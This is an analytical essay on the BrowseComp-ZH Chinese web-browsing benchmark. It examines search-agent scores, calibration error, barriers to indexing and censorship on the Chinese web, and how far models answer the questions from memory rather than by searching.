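| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.8% | 31.5% | Liu and colleagues |
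| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 26.5% | Liu and colleagues |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.8% | 14.2% | Lu and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 11.1% | 12.8% | Lu and colleagues |
| QwQ-32B | 13.5% | 14.5% | Lu and colleagues |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 2.4% | 1.7% | Lu and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.9% | 2.4% | *WebSailor* |

Search usually raised scores, but often only slightly, and most of the gains are within the margin of error. Two weak models, which could answer almost nothing without search, got about two and four fewer questions right with it.

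QwQ-32B appears twice, with quite different gains. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, it had search available but averaged only 1.2 tool calls per question. In *WebSailor*, it gained 7.9 points when run inside Search-o1, a framework that lets a reasoning model pause its reasoning to look something up.

### DeepSeek-R1 with and without search

DeepSeek-R1 scored 23.2% from memory, but DeepSeek's own app scored 7.6% with reasoning and search switched on. This 15.6-point fall is about ten times the largest fall in the table above. *WebSailor* also reports a high score for R1 without search, 26.3%, which supports the score from memory.

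The model answered 67 questions correctly without looking anything up, while the app answered only 22 correctly. The app therefore failed on at least 45 questions that the model had answered correctly.

Zhou and colleagues hypothesize that R1 relied on unreliable pages, which overrode its more accurate knowledge. An experiment could test this by giving R1 each question with and without the same search results and checking whether its wrong answers came from the pages, but the paper does not include one.

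There are other possible explanations, and some of them fit together with this one.

**The app searched only once.** These questions usually need more than one search, which explains why search added little. It doesn't explain why the model got some questions wrong that it had answered correctly without search. The pages it found must have misled it on those, so a narrower version of the paper's explanation is plausible again.

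Only the bare models were told to answer from their own knowledge. The search products were given just the answer format, though the DeepSeek app may also have added its own instructions. DeepSeek has published a prompt that its website and app use for web search. The Chinese version, reprinted in *本地部署的DeepSeek*, puts the user's question after the search results. In it, DeepSeek warns the model that some results may be irrelevant and should be filtered out, but also tells it to base its answer on several relevant pages. If the app still used this prompt in April, the bare R1 was told to use its memory and the app's R1 was told to use the pages. That difference alone could have reduced the number of correct answers.

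**The app may not have run the same model.** The paper treats the app's Deep Think mode as R1 with search added, but testers couldn't inspect what was running. Temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is, matters little here. DeepSeek says the app's temperature was 0.6, and Zhou and colleagues used the same value for the bare models that allowed it.

**The question writers had tested their drafts on DeepSeek's search.** This check, the search-engine check and the ten-minute check all worked to exclude questions that a quick search could answer, but none targeted questions that a model could answer from memory. The final set was therefore bound to make a single search look weak compared with recall. The DeepSeek check probably had only a modest effect, because the annotators revised a question only when GPT-4o also answered it correctly, and making a question vaguer also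 makes it harder to answer from memory.

Later results make it unlikely that R1 is simply bad at using search. On the English questions, *WebSailor* reports that R1 scored 2.0% without tools and 9.5% as a browsing agent. On the Chinese questions, R1-0528, an update from May 2025, scored 28.7% without browsing according to Lu and colleagues, and 35.7% with search according to DeepSeek. This 7-point gain is slightly smaller than its margin of error, but in the April test R1 scored lower with search than without it. DeepSeek notes that R1-0528 searched through a "pre-defined workflow", so it may not have chosen every step itself.

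*BrowseMaster* uses R1-0528 to plan and the original R1 to search. R1 writes short programs that send many queries at once and filter the pages. The planner receives only condensed findings, so irrelevant text doesn't interrupt its reasoning. If its confidence in an answer is low, it discards its previous reasoning and tries a new strategy. The pair scored 46.5% on 200 randomly chosen questions from the test.

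R1-0528 is a better model than the R1 of April. DeepSeek describes it as less prone to making things up and better at calling tools, which probably explains part of the improvement from 7.6% to 46.5%. But the update alone can't explain such a large gain, because R1-0528 scored only a few points more than R1 without search. Most likely, one poorly targeted search returned pages of little use, and the app's instructions led the model to rely on them anyway. If so, the authors were right that poor pages displaced correct answers, but the main cause was how the app searched in April 2025.

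### Confidence and calibration error

Zhou and colleagues used the confidence each system gave with its answers to calculate the calibration error, the average gap between a system's stated confidence and its accuracy.

They sorted each system's answers into five bands by confidence: 0–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80% and 80–100%. For each band, they took the difference between the average confidence and the share of answers that were correct. They then averaged the differences, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

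calibration error = Σ ( *nᵢ* / *N* ) × | *accᵢ* − *confᵢ* |

Here *nᵢ* is the number of answers in band *i*, *N* is the total number of answers, *accᵢ* is the share of answers in that band that are correct, and *confᵢ* is the average confidence for those answers.

Suppose a system gives 200 answers with 90% confidence and gets 10% of them right, and gives another 89 with 50% confidence and gets 30% right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 80 points for the first group and 20 for the second. The calibration error is (200/289) × 80 + (89/289) × 20, or about 61.5%. Most of the systems in the test were roughly this overconfident.

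Zhou and colleagues conclude that adding search makes calibration worse, and they cite DeepSeek-R1, whose calibration error rose from 59% to 65%. R1 was probably less confident with search than without it, but its accuracy fell even further than its confidence. Average confidence can't exceed accuracy plus calibration error, so with search it was at most 72.6%. Without search it was about 82%, assuming that R1 was overconfident in every confidence band.

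In the other DeepSeek pair, calibration error was lower with search. V3 had an error of 72% without search, and the app's standard mode, which presumably ran V3, had an error of 66% with it. Across the whole test, the search products had an average error of 49%, and the models without search had 67%. Leaving out Deep Research raises the search products' average only to 54%. These averages compare different models, so they don't prove that search improves calibration, but they also don't support the claim that search generally worsens it.

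Deep Research had the lowest calibration error of the 24 systems, at 9%. Its accuracy was 42.9%, so its average confidence must have been between about 34% and 52%, roughly matching how often it was right. But a low calibration error doesn't show that a system's confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A system that gave 43% confidence to every answer and got 43% of them right would have a calibration error of zero, even though its confidence would not help anyone decide which answers to trust.

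## Whether the Chinese web is what makes the questions hard

In *BrowseComp-ZH*, Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to the Chinese web itself. Facts are scattered under inconsistent names across sites such as Baidu Baike (the online encyclopedia of the search company Baidu), Zhihu (a question-and-answer site) and government portals, and search engines often miss deep or specialised pages. Chinese sentences also leave out subjects and rely on idiom and allusion, which can make keyword searches fail. The abstract also mentions censorship but gives no details.

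They give no measurements to support these arguments. They don't count the questions whose evidence is on a page that some search engine can't read, and they don't test one system with two different search engines. They also don't mention WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, whose public accounts work much like a news portal and are an obvious example of Chinese writing that outside search engines may not reach.

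If the claim is right, search products with better access to Chinese sites should have an advantage on these questions, and a system should do worse on them than on comparable English ones. Published scores allow a rough check of both predictions, which follows the direct evidence about the Chinese web.

### How a page gets into a search engine

A search engine first crawls the web, downloading pages and following their links to more pages. It then indexes the pages by recording what each one contains. When someone types a query, it ranks the indexed pages by how well they fit. A page can drop out at any of these stages. Google tells site owners in Europe that it does not guarantee inclusion or ranking, and that it may remove pages for legal reasons or because they are spam or lack relevance.

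A website can ask crawlers to stay away through robots.txt, a public file that lists which crawlers may visit which addresses. Compliance is voluntary, according to *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), a study of how artists try to keep AI crawlers off their work. But Cui, Zha and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all said their AI crawlers obey the file, so a site can mostly keep those companies out.

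A login wall limits what a search engine can index, because the crawler gets only what a visitor without an account gets. If the site shows such visitors only the first paragraph, a search for a fact further down won't find the page. Content inside an app may have no public address, so the crawler can't visit it.

A browsing agent can get around some of this by opening pages that search engines don't show. Baidu Baike, for example, puts each entry's title in its web address, so an agent that already suspects the painting form is 锦灰堆 can try the encyclopedia entry directly, though Baidu may block automated visitors. Poor indexing makes the search hardest when the agent has no candidate yet.

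### What outside engines can read

Reuters' *WeChat makes content searchable on Google and Bing* (2021) reported that articles from WeChat public accounts had begun to appear on both engines. The only engine Reuters names as having access before then is Sogou, which Tencent owns. The checks covered a few days in October 2021, so they don't show what Google or Bing could read in April 2025, when Zhou and colleagues published their results.

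Even WeChat's own search misses some accounts. In support notes from December 2025, WeChat responds to account owners who can't find their own accounts. One owner's privacy settings blocked searches by name, and another's account description contained sensitive words. These cases concern whole accounts, and the notes don't show how common they are.

The only source on Zhihu's restrictions is weak, an undated blog post by Java Tech Enthusiast. *Why Zhihu Forced Login and What It Means for Users* reports that visitors without an account can no longer read whole answers on the website, because clicking to expand one opens a login window, and that Zhihu changed its robots.txt to hinder search crawlers. Baidu probably has better access than foreign search engines, because it invested in Zhihu in 2019 and its mobile app then began to show Zhihu content directly in search results.

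In the best-documented change, Baidu Baike altered its robots.txt on 8 August 2024 to bar Google's and Bing's crawlers, according to South China Morning Post's *Baidu blocks Google, Bing from scraping content amid demand for data*, which relied on archived copies of the file. Earlier that day, the file had still let both crawlers visit most of the encyclopedia's nearly 30 million entries. Such a block stops new visits but doesn't erase what a search engine has already stored, so older entries could stay searchable for a while as new ones failed to appear.

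Chinese companies have better access to some of these sites, but each mainly to its own. Baidu has the encyclopedia and a commercial link to Zhihu, while Tencent has WeChat. An agent that relies on any single search engine will therefore miss something.

How much this matters for the 289 questions depends on where their evidence is. The annotators recorded at least one web address for each question, so counting those addresses by site would show how many questions depend on a walled platform, meaning a site or app that outside search engines can't fully read. Zhou and colleagues don't publish such a count. They required facts that anyone could confirm from reliable sources, which probably steered the annotators away from answers found only in a WeChat article or behind Zhihu's login, but would not have steered them away from Baidu Baike.

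### Names, allusions and missing subjects

In the painting question, a search can fail because the art form has more than one name. The answer, 锦灰堆, is one of several names for pictures that imitate a pile of torn and burnt papers. Another is 八破 (*bapo*, "eight brokens"), which has no character in common with it. An agent that finds 八破 first might search for it together with the words for a provincial heritage list. If the province registered the form as 锦灰堆 and the page never uses 八破, the search terms won't match the page. The agent may then conclude that no province listed the form and drop the right candidate.

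English names cause the same trouble. MyDramaList calls the drama *Romance of Our Parents*, while Zhou and colleagues translate its title as *Love of Parents*. An agent that searches in English under one title can miss a page that uses the other.

Other variants are harmless. The drama question calls the New Year gala 春晚, which is short for 春节联欢晚会. A strict text match would fail because the two characters aren't adjacent in the full name, but the abbreviation is so common that any search engine with good Chinese coverage should treat both names as the same.

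Omitted subjects cause more difficulty for the agent interpreting the question than for the search engine. The drama question omits the starting point of "six years later", and no search engine can supply it. The agent has to notice the gap and try more than one reading, which tests reasoning more than access to the Chinese web.

English questions use allusive clues too. One in *LiveBrowseComp* refers to the World Health Organization as an agency "whose acronym doubles as an English interrogative pronoun". Searching for that phrase would be nearly useless, but a language model can work out that it means WHO and search for that instead. It can do the same with many Chinese allusions. Reverse design hides names on purpose in any language. Because an agent writes its own queries, these obstacles should hinder it less than a person who pastes the question into a search box.

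Inconsistent names are the more serious problem, because an agent can't search for a name it doesn't know exists. Nobody has measured how often this problem occurs in BrowseComp-ZH. One could measure it by giving an agent a list of alternative names for everything it needs to find to reach each answer and seeing how much its score rises.

### Censored search results

Researchers have measured search censorship in China, though not on these questions. Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023) examined eight platforms available in China, including the search engines Baidu, Bing and Sogou, the microblogging site Weibo and the video platforms Bilibili and Douyin. It found more than 60,000 different censorship rules. When a query matches a rule, the platform either returns nothing or shows results only from certain sources.

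Partial censorship is probably worse for an agent than a complete block, because results from a few permitted sites look ordinary and the agent has no reason to search elsewhere. An empty page at least suggests that something is wrong with the query.

Search engines can also censor more selectively than China's national firewall. Because most sites now encrypt their traffic, the firewall can usually only block a whole site or let all of it through. A search engine can hide a site for one query and show it for another. It also conceals that the page exists, whereas the firewall produces a visible connection error.

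Bing, though owned by a foreign company, also censors results in China. Baidu had more rules, but Citizen Lab found that Bing's political rules were broader and affected more results. Bing also restricted results from more websites on average. The annotators tested their questions on three engines, including Bing's Chinese site, so a missing answer there could reflect censorship as well as difficulty. Google was another of the three, which limits the effect.

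More than half of BrowseComp-ZH's questions are about film, art, music and geography, whereas Citizen Lab's findings mostly concern political and religious content. Censorship therefore probably affects few questions directly. But the official categories of restricted content are broad, and Chinese clean-up campaigns have also targeted fan communities, divination and "historical nihilism", the official label for accounts of the past that depart from the Communist Party's. Such restrictions could affect a question about a disgraced actor or a disputed historical event.

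An agent's location also affects which pages it can open. *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025) describes an earlier study by Jiang, who compared Baidu and Google on 3,160 search results. Baidu returned 171 links to pages that were inaccessible in China, and Google returned 400. An agent running abroad could open those pages. Jiang also found that Baidu often hid links to Hudong Baike, a rival encyclopedia, possibly as much for competitive reasons as for political ones.

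### Pages that disappear

In May 2024, the blogger He Jiayan published an essay on WeChat, soon removed by censors, arguing that the Chinese internet was collapsing. His main evidence was a Baidu search for Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, limited to pages from 22 May 1998 to 22 May 2005. The search returned one article, which dated from 2021, according to Radio Free Asia's *Chinese researchers say internet archives are fast disappearing*. In a passage that China Media Project translated, he predicted that the first two decades of the century would be missing from the historical record.

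The search is weak evidence of how much has disappeared, because it only shows what Baidu returns under a date filter, and that filter is unreliable: it put a 2021 article between 1998 and 2005. Pages from those years may still be online with the wrong date, or Baidu may have stopped listing them. A New York Times reporter (2024) also tried some of the essay's examples on Baidu, but wrote that nobody can determine exactly how much has gone.

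The Pew Research Center has a better figure for the web as a whole. It found that 38% of pages online in 2013 were no longer available about ten years later, according to the introduction to a translation of the essay in Link mailing list's *The "Accelerating Collapse" of a country Internet*. At a constant rate, that would be a little under 5% a year. The rate may well be higher in China, where the essay attributes the losses to tightening regulation and self-censorship as well as the ordinary causes, but no comparable Chinese measurement exists.

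Pages that vanished before the annotators wrote BrowseComp-ZH's questions can't have made any of them unanswerable, because the annotators could only use facts they could still confirm. Those losses could have made a question harder, by leaving only one page with a fact that ten pages once had. Losses since April 2025 are a bigger threat. At Pew's average rate, about 8% of the pages would be gone by the end of 2026, although another page will often have the same fact.

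### Chinese search products in the first test

All the Chinese products trailed OpenAI's Deep Research in the first test, though they should have led if access to Chinese sites were the main obstacle. But Yuanbao, Kimi and DeepSeek searched only once per question, and that alone could explain most of their deficit.

Doubao, Perplexity and Deep Research all searched repeatedly, so they make a fairer comparison. Doubao scored 3.4 points above Perplexity, an American product, which is well within the margin of error, and 16.9 points below Deep Research. Any advantage Doubao had in reaching Chinese pages was smaller than the other differences between these products.

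Tencent makes Yuanbao and also owns WeChat, but Zhou and colleagues don't record which sources any of the products searched. If Yuanbao could search WeChat articles in April 2025, then access to the best-known walled platform wasn't enough to raise a single-search product's score above 12.2%. If it couldn't, its score isn't evidence about WeChat. Testing Yuanbao with and without WeChat articles would settle this, but the paper reports only one score for it.

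The way the annotators selected questions also works against Chinese engines. Their first-page check removed questions that Baidu could have answered at once, including any where its better access would have been decisive. A Chinese index might help more with ordinary questions than it appears to here.

### The same systems in English and Chinese

The second prediction was that systems should do worse in Chinese than in English. OpenAI's own paper on BrowseComp has English scores for three systems that were also in the first Chinese test:

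| System | Web search | English set | Chinese set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 0.6% | 6.2% |
| OpenAI o1 | No | 9.9% | 29.1% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | Yes | 51.5% | 42.9% |

The two models without search did much better on the Chinese questions, so these were easier to answer from memory. Deep Research, the only one of the three that searched, did 8.6 points worse on them, which is more than the margin of error of about 6 points. Of all the published scores, these best support the claim that the Chinese web is what makes the questions hard.

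The comparison still rests on one system, OpenAI's Deep Research. OpenAI had trained it on data meant to make it good at questions like those in BrowseComp, the English test, which would raise its English score. While preparing the test, OpenAI had also checked that an early version of Deep Research couldn't solve the questions, which would lower that score. The size of either effect is unknown.

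By 2026, the pattern had reversed. *LiveBrowseComp* has scores for eleven models with search on both sets, as averages over four attempts:

| Model | English set | Chinese set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.4% | 65.0% | +13.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4% | 74.6% | +13.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4% | 74.8% | +12.4 |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0% | 68.7% | +9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 78.2% | +8.9 |
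| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 74.8% | +7.8 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 66.1% | +5.7 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 73.5% | +5.5 |
| GPT 5.4 | 72.1% | 75.3% | +3.2 |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 79.2% | +1.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6% | 62.3% | +1.7 |

All eleven models did better in Chinese, by 7.6 points on average, and eight of the differences exceed a margin of error of roughly 4.5 points. But every model answered the same two sets of questions, so the eight differences are not independent evidence. If the Chinese questions happen to be easy for current models, all eleven benefit.

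Familiarity with Chinese doesn't explain much of the difference. The eight models from Chinese companies gained 8.0 points on average, and the three American ones gained 6.6.

According to the paper, these scores come from its own runs, in which every model used the same agent software and searched through serper.dev, a commercial service that supplies Google results. But DeepSeek had reported exactly the same scores for V3.2, 51.4% and 65.0%. A match to the decimal on both sets is unlikely by chance, so some of the scores in the table may come from developers' reports instead. If so, the search set-ups behind them differ.

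If the description is accurate, these results limit how much of the difficulty the Chinese web can explain. Baidu Baike had blocked Google's crawler since August 2024, and there is no sign that the other barriers were lifted before the 2026 test. Yet agents searching through Google's index answered between 62% and 79% of the questions. The best score in April 2025 was 42.9%, so better models and agents could overcome most of the difficulty at that time without better access to Chinese sites.

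The Chinese web may still be hard to search. Models may already know more of the Chinese answers, as the closed-book scores from 2025 suggest, and need the web only to confirm them. The questions themselves may also be easier, but without a human trial on the Chinese set, every measure of their difficulty depends on AI systems.

The models also rank in a similar order on the English and Chinese sets. *LiveBrowseComp* found a rank correlation of 0.87 between the English and Chinese scores, where 1 would mean an identical order. If handling the Chinese web took a distinct skill that only some models had, the two rankings should differ more than they do. Kimi K2.5 is a partial exception, ranking eighth on the English set and last on the Chinese.

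### Thirteen languages in one test

HyperBrowseComp, the multilingual set by Aji and colleagues, has 423 questions, 34 of them Chinese. It is a better check on the role of stored knowledge because they tested 500 draft questions on seven models without internet access. They removed 77 questions that either two or more models answered correctly, or one model did when the answer was too specific to be a likely guess.

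Aji and colleagues tested nine combinations of model and search tools, and all nine still did better on the Chinese questions than on the whole set. The best overall, Gemini 3.7 Flash with its built-in search, got 41.2% of the Chinese questions right and 31.7% of the full set. With only 34 Chinese questions, the margin of error on that score is about 17 points either way, so this is weak evidence that Chinese is easier, but it does count against the idea that Chinese is unusually hard.

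This system scored lowest on German questions, at 13.2%, and highest on Vietnamese ones, at 60.0%. Aji and colleagues point out that the questions may differ in difficulty between languages, since the annotators wrote each language's questions separately and the team didn't standardise them. The low German score is unlikely to mean that German websites are harder to search than Chinese ones, because most German websites are open to Google.

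A small trial with people supports that caution. Native speakers tried ten questions each in Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese, without help from AI:

| Language | People | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Median time for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 35 minutes |
| Thai | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 60 minutes |
| Vietnamese | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 58 minutes |

The model did no better in Indonesian than in Thai, but people did twice as well in Indonesian and took much less time. Ten questions per language is too few to rank the languages, but the trial shows why a low AI score in a language isn't enough evidence that the language's web is to blame.

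The form of the evidence seems to matter at least as much as the language. About two thirds of the questions in HyperBrowseComp need something other than plain text, such as a video or a scanned document. Gemini 3.7 Flash answered 43.9% of the 41 questions that needed only web pages and 16.7% of the 78 that involved an image. BrowseComp-ZH has no such breakdown, but a question whose evidence is in a television programme or a scanned local history would be hard for a text-based agent in any language.

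HyperBrowseComp provides no evidence about walled platforms, because Aji and colleagues excluded sources that require payment, a login or membership of a private group. It tests only what is hard to find on the open web, in Chinese and twelve other languages.

### Changing only the search engine

The most direct test of the authors' claim would run one agent on BrowseComp-ZH several times, changing only the search engine. Nobody appears to have published such a test. *LiveBrowseComp* acknowledges that, because its own results rely on a single search service, a model's apparent searching ability may partly reflect what that service has indexed.

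Aji and colleagues come closest to testing this, using their own questions. They ran each of three models both with its developer's built-in search tool and with Exa, an independent search service. The last two columns below are calculated from their totals after removing the Chinese questions.

| Model | Chinese, built-in | Chinese, Exa | Other languages, built-in | Other languages, Exa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
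| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 14 of 34 | 14 of 34 | 30.8% | 20.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 of 34 | 11 of 34 | 25.2% | 17.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 of 34 | 10 of 34 | 18.8% | 26.5% |

In the other twelve languages, changing the search tool shifted scores by 8 to 10 points. The Gemini models were less accurate without Google's own search, while GPT-5.6 Sol improved with the change. The search tool can therefore matter as much as the choice between two competing models, and a score reported without its search tool is hard to interpret.

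The Gemini models lost no accuracy on the Chinese questions. One possible reason is that Google's advantage on the other questions comes partly from YouTube. Video is involved in 39% of all the questions, but mainland Chinese video is mostly on other sites. The result could also be chance. If Gemini 3.7 Flash had lost the same share of its correct answers on the Chinese questions as on the others, it would have dropped from 14 correct to about 9, and a difference of five could easily be luck in a sample of 34 questions.

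Switching tools changed both the search engine and how the models read pages. With Exa, they could open pages and read up to 20,000 characters of each, whereas with built-in search they had no separate tool for opening pages and relied on what the search returned. Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain may come from reading more of each page.

A proper comparison of search engines on BrowseComp-ZH would switch the agent between Google, Baidu and Sogou while keeping the model, instructions, step limit and page-opening tool fixed. Because each engine would be tested on the same 289 questions, differences of around 6 points should be detectable. It would also help to record, for every failure, whether the engine's index lacked the needed page or the agent never searched for it, since only missing pages would support the claim about indexing.

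## How many questions models answer without searching

Agents sometimes answer correctly because the model already knew the answer before searching. There were signs of this in the April 2025 results, where OpenAI's o1 answered 84 of the 289 questions (29.1%) with no web access. In May 2026, researchers from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the social media company Xiaohongshu tested newer models without search for their paper *LiveBrowseComp*. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 answered 62.0% of the BrowseComp-ZH questions correctly at least once in four attempts.

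### Six models without tools

The researchers tested six models, without any search or browsing tools, on questions from BrowseComp, BrowseComp-ZH and two other sets, Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions) and GAIA (tasks for general-purpose assistants). They instructed the models to compare each clue with what they knew, commit to an answer that fitted most of the clues, and make an educated guess when unsure.

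Six models' pass@4 scores on four question sets average 38.9%. They range from 20.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro on the English BrowseComp to 62.0% for Kimi K2.6 on the Chinese questions. Every model therefore answered at least a fifth of the Chinese questions from memory at least once.

With tools, V4 Pro gained 49.4 points on the English questions. MiniMax M2.5 scored much higher without tools, at 44.5%, and gained 28.5 points, which left the two about three points apart. On the Chinese questions, too, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.5 did well from memory, but other models gained the most from tools. The researchers infer that a score with tools reflects both knowing answers and finding them. They are surely right, but this pattern is weak evidence, because a model that already answers 62% of the questions can gain at most 38 points.

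In the closed-book runs, the researchers switched off DeepSeek V4's reasoning mode, while Kimi K2.6 could reason at length before answering. Reasoning seems to help models recall obscure facts, so V4 Pro may know more than its 20.4% score indicates. If it reasoned in the runs with tools, some of its 49.4-point gain came from reasoning rather than search.

### What 62% over four attempts means

Kimi K2.6 scored 74.8% on BrowseComp-ZH with search (avg@4) and 62.0% without it (pass@4). Because pass@4 is more lenient than avg@4, the 13-point difference probably understates how much search adds.

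The model answered 62.0% of the questions correctly at least once in four closed-book attempts (pass@4), so its average accuracy could be anywhere from 15.5% to 62.0%. The average is 15.5% if it got each of those questions right only once, and 62.0% if it got them right all four times.

The bottom of that range is unlikely. If every question had the same chance *p* of a right answer on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, then

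1 − (1 − *p*)⁴ = 0.62

which gives *p* = 21.5%. If the model finds some questions easier than others, as it must, it needs a higher average to reach the same 62%. So the closed-book average is probably above 21.5%, and search adds somewhere between 13 and 53 points.

o1's score of 29.1% came from one attempt per question and falls inside the same range. Kimi K2.6 can probably answer more of the questions without searching than o1 could, but the 62.0% doesn't prove it.

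The two scores set a minimum for how much search contributed. Even if the agent had answered every question in the 62% correctly on every attempt with tools, those questions would contribute only 62.0 points to its 74.8% average. At least 12.8 points therefore came from questions it never got right without tools. Those questions make up 38% of the set, so with tools it answered them correctly at least a third of the time. It might have solved a few of them from memory on a fifth attempt, but search probably accounts for most of these correct answers.

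### Searching with the evidence removed

The researchers ran two further experiments on BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues' version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents. Both used only English questions, so the results may not carry over to BrowseComp-ZH. In the first, the researchers removed from the search index every document that supported a right answer. They left the irrelevant documents and the "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help. The agents could search as usual but could never find a document that confirmed a right answer.

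| Model | No tools (pass@4) | Search without supporting documents (pass@4) |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

All six did far worse with this search than with none. The researchers conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses, and that fruitless searches lead them away from correct guesses.

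Part of the drop probably comes from the instructions. The closed-book instructions asked for a best guess, whereas the paper's standard instructions for search agents tell them to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that remembered the right answer but dropped it after finding no support was following its instructions. Some users would prefer that to a confident guess, but it doesn't raise accuracy. Running the agents with search while also allowing them to fall back on memory would separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of searching.

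The experiment is also harsher than the live web, where a few supporting pages may be missing but rarely all. Even so, the result resembles DeepSeek-R1's drop in accuracy with search switched on in April 2025, and it makes it more believable that poor pages displaced correct answers.

### Where the search queries come from

For the second experiment, the researchers traced each query to where its key information first appeared. On the drama question, an agent might search for the home town of Mei Ting's husband. That query would count as the model's own if the model had recalled that she starred in a family drama, but as coming from retrieval if the agent had first seen her name on a page about Huzhou.

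For every model, more than half of the queries were the model's own, and the share rose as the search went on, even though an agent has more retrieved material to work with by then. According to the paper, the share exceeded 60% in later rounds, while The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* puts it at 70% to 80%.

The agents also made little use of the evidence they found. The researchers counted a supporting document as used if its evidence appeared in the agent's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. The share used ranged from 24.7% for GLM 5.1 to 32.2% for DeepSeek V3.2. These figures may understate how much the agents took in, because the English questions have about six supporting documents each, and an agent that has already confirmed a clue has no reason to mention a second page that confirms it.

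### Guessing first and then checking

The researchers treat this reliance on memory as a failure, which they call "intrinsic knowledge dependence". But guessing an answer and then checking it is also a way of searching, and people often do it. Someone who watches a lot of Chinese television would start the drama question by listing dramas that might fit, not by looking for every actress with a husband from Huzhou.

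This strategy is especially sensible for reverse-designed questions, which are hard to work out from the clues but easy to check once there is a candidate answer. Checking is also useful because Kimi K2.6 may have given one right answer and three wrong ones to many of the questions in its 62%, and an agent that can search has a way to choose among them.

The more serious problem is that a high score doesn't show how well an agent would do when it can't recall any candidate answers. People often need search most in that situation, such as when they ask about something that happened last month.

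### English questions about recent facts

The researchers wrote a new English set, also called LiveBrowseComp, to test this. Each of its 335 questions depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before they built the set. The facts come from six regularly updated sources, including a film database, a list of software vulnerabilities and an earthquake catalogue. They excluded facts that had received wide attention, since models can pick up major news quickly.

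One question describes a film about diaspora whose director is also its lead performer, and says that one of its two production companies is named after a 1970s budgeting method. The answer is *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute documentary released in March 2026. Other answers are older. A question about a newly disclosed software flaw asks when a related flaw in another product occurred, and the answer is 2020.

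Three people tried each question with web search, and the researchers dropped it if any of them solved it within 30 minutes. The researchers also dropped a question if checkers found older pages that could replace all the recent ones.

Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, the eleven models averaged between 28.0% (MiniMax M2.5) and 43.2% (GPT 5.4), compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The mean drop from BrowseComp was about 29 points, but Seed 2.0 lost 35.8 points and DeepSeek V3.2 only 13.8.

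The new questions could be harder, so the researchers had people try both sets. They solved 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions and 30% of the BrowseComp ones, in similar amounts of time. This is good evidence that the loss of stored knowledge explains much of the fall, but it isn't conclusive, because some obstacles could hinder agents but hardly bother people. A page published last month may not be in the search index yet, and a database may block automated visitors but not people.

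The agents also settled many BrowseComp questions within a few rounds, as one would expect if they already suspected the answer. On LiveBrowseComp, they settled far fewer questions that quickly, and their searches were typically longer.

The researchers also argue that BrowseComp rankings don't carry over to the new set. The rank correlation between the two is 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH. With only eleven models, this difference could easily be due to chance.

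### Recent facts in Chinese

LiveBrowseComp has no Chinese questions, but *EvoBrowseComp*, published in June 2026 by researchers at Tencent and Northeastern University in China, has 400 in Chinese and 400 in English. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote the questions, working in three roles. In the first, it collected facts from the live web and turned them into a question. In the second, it discarded unreliable facts and older facts that were too well known. In the third, it drew each question as a graph of linked facts and looked for shortcuts to the answer. Every final answer had to depend on a fact from 2026.

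The researchers plan to update the set every year by testing the strongest current models on it without tools, removing the questions that most of the models answer correctly, and generating replacements from newer facts. BrowseComp-ZH has never had a filter like this.

Three models have scores on both Chinese sets:

| Model | BrowseComp-ZH, with tools | EvoBrowseComp Chinese, with tools | EvoBrowseComp Chinese, no tools |
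|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 72.7% | 30.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 70.3% | 34.5% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65.0% | 30.5% | 10.3% |

Memory explains only part of the falls of 34 to 42 points, because EvoBrowseComp is also harder in other ways. Its Chinese questions are more than twice as long on average, and their graphs have more steps. The researchers also allowed only 40 tool calls per question, while the BrowseComp-ZH scores come from developers' own reports. The limit greatly affects some models' scores. DeepSeek V4 Flash exceeded it on 82.5% of the Chinese questions at its maximum reasoning setting and scored 10.8%. At a lower setting, it exceeded the limit less often and scored 24.8%. Some questions are also faulty. When people checked a sample of 400, 12.2% failed at least one check of the facts, the wording or the answer.

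People working without AI solved 20% of the Chinese questions within two hours. Six of the twelve models tested did better, led by Claude Opus 4.8 at 38.3%. A low score on fresh questions therefore doesn't mean an agent searches worse than a person.

Models may do better on BrowseComp-ZH than on the English BrowseComp because they already know more of the answers. That would explain why the Chinese advantage mostly disappears on the fresh facts in EvoBrowseComp, where ten of the twelve models did worse in Chinese than in English. Some of the reversal may be due to EvoBrowseComp's Chinese questions being longer, and people also solved slightly fewer of them (20% against 24% in English).

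### Knowledge, guesses and leaks

A model can answer a BrowseComp-ZH question without searching if it learned the facts in training, if it guesses well from the constraints, or if its training data included the question and answer.

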